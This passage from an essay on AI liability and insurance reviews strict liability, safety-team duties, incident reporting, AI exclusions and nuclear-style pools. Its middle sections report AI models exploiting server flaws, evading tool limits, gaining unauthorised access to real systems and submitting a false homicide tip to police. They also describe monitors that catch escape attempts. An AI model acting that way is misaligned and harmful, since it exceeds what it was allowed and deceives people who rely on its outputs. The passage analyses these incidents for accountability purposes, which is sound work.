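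US courts may impose strict liability for some of what AI makers do, despite Calo's doubt that they will impose it on those companies. Courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Testing hundreds of hacking agents with their safety filters off fits that description better than selling a chatbot does.

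OpenAI could answer that such tests protect the public by revealing what its models can do. It could also argue, as its critics do, that proper isolation would have kept the agents inside. Strict liability is for activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, so the right claim would then be ordinary negligence. But that argument would also help to prove that OpenAI was careless.

### What a safety team can be held to

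Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that advanced AI will resist or escape human control. Requiring a safety team to prove that a model will never misbehave would therefore be unfair. But a court or an employer can reasonably expect the team to test carefully, maintain safeguards, stop dangerous work and report what went wrong.

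Testing can cause harm as well as reveal it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed cases in which Claude models had exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

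In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms, although they did prohibit logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive.

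Few people writing those instructions would have thought of a murder tip. But Anthropic chose the pages at random, so it could not know the context beforehand. A list of forbidden acts is a weak safeguard in that situation, because the team has to think of each one. A rule that the model may read pages but send nothing would have covered the police form without anyone having to imagine it.

*Safeguards* include checking that a test environment works as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by one outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Checking for an internet connection requires no theory of how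 the model thinks, so it is fair to demand it of both companies.

In another case, the developer and the operator were separate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute controlled the internet connection and Anthropic had trained the model, so each would bear some responsibility.

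A team also needs the authority to stop a test. If LASST's dates are right, somebody at OpenAI had that authority on 5 July. It matters more who approved the restart two days later and what evidence that person needed. If the safety team objected and managers overruled it, the managers should bear the blame. If nobody asked the team, OpenAI had a weakness similar to Uber's, where no particular person was responsible for asking about jaywalkers.

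Software can sometimes stop a test faster than people can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. By 9 October, Anthropic had also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

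*Reporting* depends on detection, which was slow in Philadelphia. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on a Wednesday in October. That was 81 days later, somewhat longer than the two months that news reports gave. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic was lucky that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the tip did little harm.

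Anthropic's search for the earlier hacking incidents shows why detection takes time. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth from January 2026 because it left out some transcripts in which the model had internet access. After finding the fourth in August, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. The organisation affected in January went at least six months without being notified.

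A victim can't protect itself or make a claim during such a delay. It would be reasonable to require companies to monitor high-risk tests as they run, and to notify victims within days of finding a problem. A fixed deadline for finding every problem would be much harder to justify.

Safety teams also write the reports that executives and outsiders rely on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's case that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, with sections on its monitoring and its review of models before internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

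Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions before publication. Still, a veto weakens such reviews as evidence, because the public might never see an unfavourable one. METR had much more access, and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, when it later reviewed a different section in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

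Such reviews could matter in a later negligence case, because a company that outsiders have told about its weak monitoring can hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason to avoid scrutiny, since one that searches 481 million transcripts and invites critics in produces evidence against itself that a competitor that investigates less does not. Requiring every developer to search and report would reduce that disadvantage.

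### Why the law usually reaches the firm

LASST sued two OpenAI organisations but none of their employees. Plaintiffs in civil cases normally do this, because an employer generally has to pay for wrongs its staff commit at work and has far more money than they do. A victim who sues the company also doesn't have to find out which engineer left a connection open. An employee can be personally liable for carelessness, but California law generally requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs.

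An injunction also has to bind whoever can change the practice. A court could order one engineer not to restart a test, but OpenAI could give the task to somebody else.

Fear of personal lawsuits could also make systems less safe, because engineers might avoid writing down their doubts, and then nobody could act on them. The engineer who recorded a problem most clearly would be the easiest to sue, much as the camera in Uber's car made Vasquez easy to prosecute.

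But the people who approve a dangerous test may lose nothing when the company pays. Some plaintiffs therefore sue senior people as well. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), in a separate case about ChatGPT, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI organisations. If individuals are to be liable, it makes more sense to start with someone who can delay a release or pay for better safeguards than with a tester who can only recommend these steps.

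## Insurance: who carries the loss when behaviour cannot be predicted

When a company owes money for what its AI did, an insurer often pays. The insurer can cover accidents it didn't predict, as long as it can roughly estimate how many its customers will have and what they will cost, and collects enough in premiums to pay for them. This makes insurance well suited to some products with learned behaviour.

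### What an insurer has to know

In 1982 Baruch Berliner proposed eight criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) condenses to six for AI. Learned behaviour mainly makes three requirements harder to meet: the insurer needs data on past losses, the losses must be largely independent, and the insurer must be able to charge careful customers less than careless ones.

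Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will get the data they need. Companies have no duty to report many AI incidents, and a victim may never learn that AI played a part. The data also go out of date, because retraining can change how a model behaves and make its past record a less reliable guide.

Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk starts without data, and that stress-testing an AI system is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power plant. Nuclear insurers had little data in the 1970s, but they estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which was about right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years.

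Stress tests find only the failures that somebody thinks to look for, which is a serious limit when a system may meet contexts nobody specified. But an insurer can use a much broader description of an accident than an engineer can. To price cover for delivery robots, it needs to know how often they knock people over, and it can learn this without anticipating the particular settings, such as a service yard, where that happens. This works for frequent, modest accidents but fails when the first accident of its kind is enormous. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers price known dangers fairly well, even with poor data, but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Covid lockdowns.

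### Ten thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each to a company with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, for a total loss of about $10 million. If all the companies run the same model, and it has a 0.1% chance per year of failing everywhere at once, the average annual loss is still $10 million, but the insurer would face no losses in most years and a $10 billion loss in a year when the model fails.

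| | Independent accidents | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation (how much the total varies) | $3.2 million | $316 million |
| Chance of a year without losses | About 0.005% | 99.9% |
| A very bad year | About $20 million | $10 billion |

If accidents are independent, $19 million is enough to pay every claim in more than 99.5% of years. The average cost is $1,000 per policy, so the insurer can make a profit by charging somewhat more than that.

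With the shared model, premiums of $1,000 would take a thousand years to add up to $10 billion. The insurer could instead ask investors to keep $10 billion available. If they wanted 5% a year for putting it at risk, the insurer would pay them $500 million a year, or $50,000 per policy. Each company would then pay $51,000 a year for cover that pays out $1,000 a year on average.

An insurer might be tempted to charge $1,000 anyway, because it would have a 97% chance of going 30 years without a claim. European solvency rules, as Trout describes them, require enough capital to survive foreseeable risks over one year with 99.5% confidence. Taken literally, they would not require the insurer to hold capital for this failure, because it happens in only 0.1% of years.

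Most systems fall somewhere between the two cases. The robots in a delivery fleet may all tend to use service yards, but an injury also requires a worker to come out of a door at the wrong moment, so the claims would be spread over months. A faulty update, however, could affect every customer on the same day. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run, so one mistake produces thousands of identical claims.

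Spreading customers over several models reduces the loss from any one failure. With five models and 2,000 customers each, the failure of one model would cost $2 billion instead of $10 billion, although some model would fail about once every 200 years. This assumes that the five don't share a weakness, which is doubtful if their developers trained them on similar data.

### Robotaxis have a claims record

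Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars. Crashes are public and fairly frequent, so insurers may be able to build reliable models of them.

The best-known figures come from a 2024 comparison by employees of Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's driverless cars had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Based on Swiss Re's claims data, human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance, which makes Waymo's totals 88% and 92% lower.

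Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, though insurance claims are harder to present favourably than a company's own crash reports. With only two injury claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The figures also reflect the roads and software of the time, so they are little help in judging the risk in the freeway construction zones that later caused Waymo trouble in California. An insurer can still use figures like these to set premiums and correct them every year, which it can't do for a kind of accident that has never happened.

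### The new exclusions

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". Ordinary policies covered hacking in the same way before anyone had priced the risk.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy language for US insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", describes them.

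| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A chatbot's bad advice makes a customer ill |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation | An AI summary calls an honest publisher a fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | A builder uses AI to design a shelf, which later falls on someone |

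The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". It's unclear whether that includes a delivery robot's route planner. An insurer could argue that a route is a response to an address. The delivery company could answer that nobody would call a route planner generative AI, and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour.

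The words "arising out of" may matter even more. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected with that estimate, even if people did everything else on the job.

Some insurers go further. W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. According to Policyholder Pulse, it applies to claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI and to claims over a company's statements about its AI.

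It is hard to tell how many customers have lost cover. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. But an insurer may file a form with a regulator and keep it in reserve, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were using them.

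Reported approval rates also differ. Big "I" reports that regulators approved just over 41% of filings from early 2026 and refused less than 1%. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that they approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The two figures cover different sets of filings, and many in the first set were probably still pending.

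### Specialist policies

Other insurers are selling the cover that these exclusions remove. Testudo, a start-up working through the Lloyd's insurance market in London, designed a policy for companies that use generative AI from outside suppliers. According to Big "I", the policy pays when AI output leads to any of these:

- financial loss to an outsider through a negligent error or false statement
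- defamation, or infringement of copyright or trademarks
- injury or property damage
- accidental disclosure of protected information

An airline in Air Canada's position would need the first item. Ordinary general liability insurance covers injury and damage, so it wouldn't normally pay for a refund that a chatbot wrongly promised.

Testudo's policy is *claims-made*, so a claim must arrive while the policy is in force. If a robot injures someone in December and the policy lapses before she claims in February, the company may have no cover. Testudo also excluded AI developers at first, reasoning that technology policies already covered them. Armilla, another start-up working with Lloyd's, and the reinsurer Munich Re sell AI cover too. Trades Coverage, however, found no replacement cover for contractors among policies from state-licensed insurers.

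A policy's limit matters as much as its trigger. Many policies limit what the insurer pays for a single underlying error, however many people sue. Suppose a company has $5 million of cover per error, and one learned mistake injures 50 people, who each lose $300,000. If the 50 injuries count as one error, the insurer pays $5 million and the company owes the other $10 million. If they count as 50 errors, the insurer may owe the full $15 million, unless the policy also has a lower limit for the year. The insurer can reasonably argue that there was one error because the model learned one faulty behaviour, and the company can reasonably argue that there were 50 because the model acted on it 50 times in different places.

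### Do insurers make systems safer?

Insurance can also cause accidents, because people have less incentive to take care when somebody else bears the loss. This is called *moral hazard*. In the earlier worked example, a robot's operator could spend $2,500 a year on care that prevented an expected $4,000 of losses. With full insurance at a fixed premium, that care would save the operator nothing.

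An insurer that can check for this care can offer $4,000 off the premium. If it can't, it has to leave part of the loss with the operator. But in this example, care pays for itself only if the operator bears at least 62.5% of the loss, which would leave the operator mostly uninsured. The case for insurers as safety inspectors therefore depends on how well they can observe the care operators take.

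Trout lists many cases in which insurers improved safety. They encouraged brick buildings in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, paid for electrical safety standards, and developed crash ratings for cars. After US laws made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. These examples show that insurers can help, but not how much, because machines, roads and regulations were changing too. Trout's longer paper cites a more direct test, in which US drivers who let an insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with and then became 30% safer.

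The same paper cites contrary evidence, including a study that found strong signs of moral hazard in car insurance. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to make firms less careful, while insurance against catastrophic spills seems to make them more careful. A plausible reason is that an insurer gains more from inspecting a client that could make a very large claim.

Schwarcz and Wolff base their pessimism on cyber insurance, which is probably a closer comparison for AI insurance than fire insurance is. Cyber insurers have mostly assessed customers with questionnaires and set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Customers also disliked intrusive checks and could go to a competitor. Lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes even discouraged investigators from recording what went wrong, because a victim might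 use the findings in court.

Trout accepts the problem with the lawyers and wants laws that force disclosure. He replies to the rest that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard.

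AI insurers are trying both approaches. Testudo promised customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits". Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard against which auditors can certify AI agents. Trout works for AIUC but says it didn't fund his research.

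A certificate is useful if it shows that an agent can't delete records without approval. It is weaker evidence about behaviour the agent learns later, so testing has to continue after the sale. Harbor's approach suits learned behaviour better in principle, because software can block a type of action without anyone predicting why an agent would attempt it. There is no claims record yet to show whether it works.

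An insurer that can't see how careful its customers are can still charge them by the trip. Trout argues that even these crude premiums discourage excessive use. That seems right, but they won't lead an operator to check its map for service yards.

### When the defendant has no money

A judgment is worth only what the defendant, or its insurer, can pay. Character.AI, which ran an AI companion chat service, was once worth over $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company announced that a buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

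The bankruptcy shows how quickly the money behind an AI product can disappear, though not that the lawsuits were justified or caused the company's failure. Suppose a similar company sells its business for $32 million. Lenders with a claim on its assets and the costs of the bankruptcy take $12 million, leaving $20 million for ordinary creditors, who are owed $100 million. People with injury claims are usually ordinary creditors in a US bankruptcy, so a family owed $5 million would get $1 million. If the company had bought liability insurance, the family could normally also seek payment from the policy, without sharing that money with the lenders.

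The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to take care, as it did for the robot operator with only $200,000 to lose.

Trout doesn't think this is the main problem with the largest AI developers, which have enormous assets, though he thinks a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt even them. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy enough insurance because insurers are wary of the multibillion-dollar lawsuits the two companies already face.

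### Compulsory cover

A government can require companies to insure before they operate, as Florida does for delivery robots. The victim then has somebody to collect from, and the company pays for some of the risk in advance. Britain goes further by making a self-driving car's insurer pay the victim first.

Requiring developers to carry liability insurance achieves little unless they can be held liable for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on AI policy, whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. Even a large policy pays nothing for an accident that the developer isn't liable for.

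Trout compares two kinds of insurance requirement for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The first would cover many companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million. Under it, he expects insurers to exclude catastrophes wherever the law allows and to wait for claims instead of studying the risk. He also expects the largest companies to insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would provide little independent inspection.

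He prefers to require only a few leading developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and no self-insurance. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Technology companies typically pay 0.3–3% for cover against professional errors. He expects that nobody would sell cover above about $500 million. A law requiring more would stop the developers from operating, unless somebody created a new insurer for them.

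Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many victims already have health insurance, so if companies become strictly liable for far more injuries, customers pay for a second layer of cover through higher prices. This could cost them more than the added safety is worth. The objection is strongest for ordinary injuries in places where most people have good health insurance. It is weaker for lost wages and pain, and it hardly applies to a catastrophe that would bankrupt the health insurers too.

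### Punitive damages for uninsurable risks

In the Noema article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could get. To address harms too large for anyone to pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases, where the developer can still pay.

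Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer has only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million. Suppose the weakness that could lead to the catastrophe also has a 1 in 100 chance of first causing a small accident, as a warning. A court could then add $9.9 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for that accident. Before the release, the developer would face a 1 in 100 chance of paying this $9.9 billion, which adds $99 million to its expected loss and brings it up to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

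The arithmetic works, but the court would need to estimate the 1 in 10,000 risk. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be ten times smaller, and nobody can currently measure such a risk precisely enough to tell the two apart. Under a standard as strict as the one in *Benavides*, a developer that had been merely careless would avoid the award. The plan also depends on a small accident happening before a large one.

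Insurers might not pay these punitive awards. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) describes a new ISO exclusion that removes cover for punitive damages from general liability policies. That would suit Weil's purpose in one way, since a developer that has to pay the award itself has more reason to avoid it.

### The nuclear precedent

Private insurers wouldn't cover the first US nuclear power plants. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for an accident and now provides two layers of funding to compensate victims.

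The owner of each plant buys $500 million of cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the rest, up to a maximum of about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors taking part, that comes to $15 billion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total at more than $16 billion, probably because it includes a surcharge for legal costs.

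The second layer costs owners almost nothing until there is an accident, and it gives each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. Trout wants AI developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, for similar reasons. Its members would share what they know about risks and could press a careless member to improve. Nuclear companies set up such a mutual in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island. If AI developers refuse, Trout would have the government require insurers to offer the cover jointly, at a higher price.

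The comparison with nuclear power has weaknesses. Five AI developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the second layer, which is spread across 95 reactors. They would have to pay just after a disaster, when investors might be abandoning the whole industry. Faults also seldom appear in all reactors at once, whereas AI developers may share data, methods and suppliers, which could give their systems the same faults.

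A nuclear accident is also easier to recognise. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If a criminal uses a model to help write a virus that shuts down hospitals, the pool's members could argue for years about whether the model caused the loss.

Finally, somebody has to bear any loss above the limit. Under Price-Anderson that could be the victims, unless Congress votes more money. European countries that follow the Paris Convention on nuclear liability add public money to the private cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the layers as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. Britain's Treasury similarly backs Pool Re, which insurers set up in 1993, after an IRA bombing in London, to cover terrorism.

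State backing makes compensation more certain, but it can weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Trout gives the US oil spill fund as an example to avoid. It gets most of its income from a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. A state-backed AI fund would need to charge by risk, and so would again face the problem of measuring that risk.

### After the insurer has paid

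The worker who tripped over the delivery robot may receive her $90,000 from the operator's insurer and still not know why the robot was in the yard. Companies often settle claims without admitting fault, and the insurer has no particular reason to learn more than it needs to decide what to pay. If it hopes to recover money from the developer, it will investigate further, but mainly to win that dispute.

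The payment doesn't establish who was to blame, because a careful operator and a reckless one may have identical policies, and their insurers would pay the worker the same amount. It also doesn't correct the robot's behaviour. The operator's insurer can require a no-go area around that yard, but only the developer can retrain the route planner for every town.

Asking for the change may not even save the insurer money. If the habit causes ten such injuries a year across the country, the claims cost $900,000. If retraining costs $2 million and the next model is due in a year, paying the claims is cheaper, but ten more people get hurt. A regulator could order the change anyway, but it would need the insurers' claims records to see the pattern. This is a good reason to require insurers to report AI injuries.
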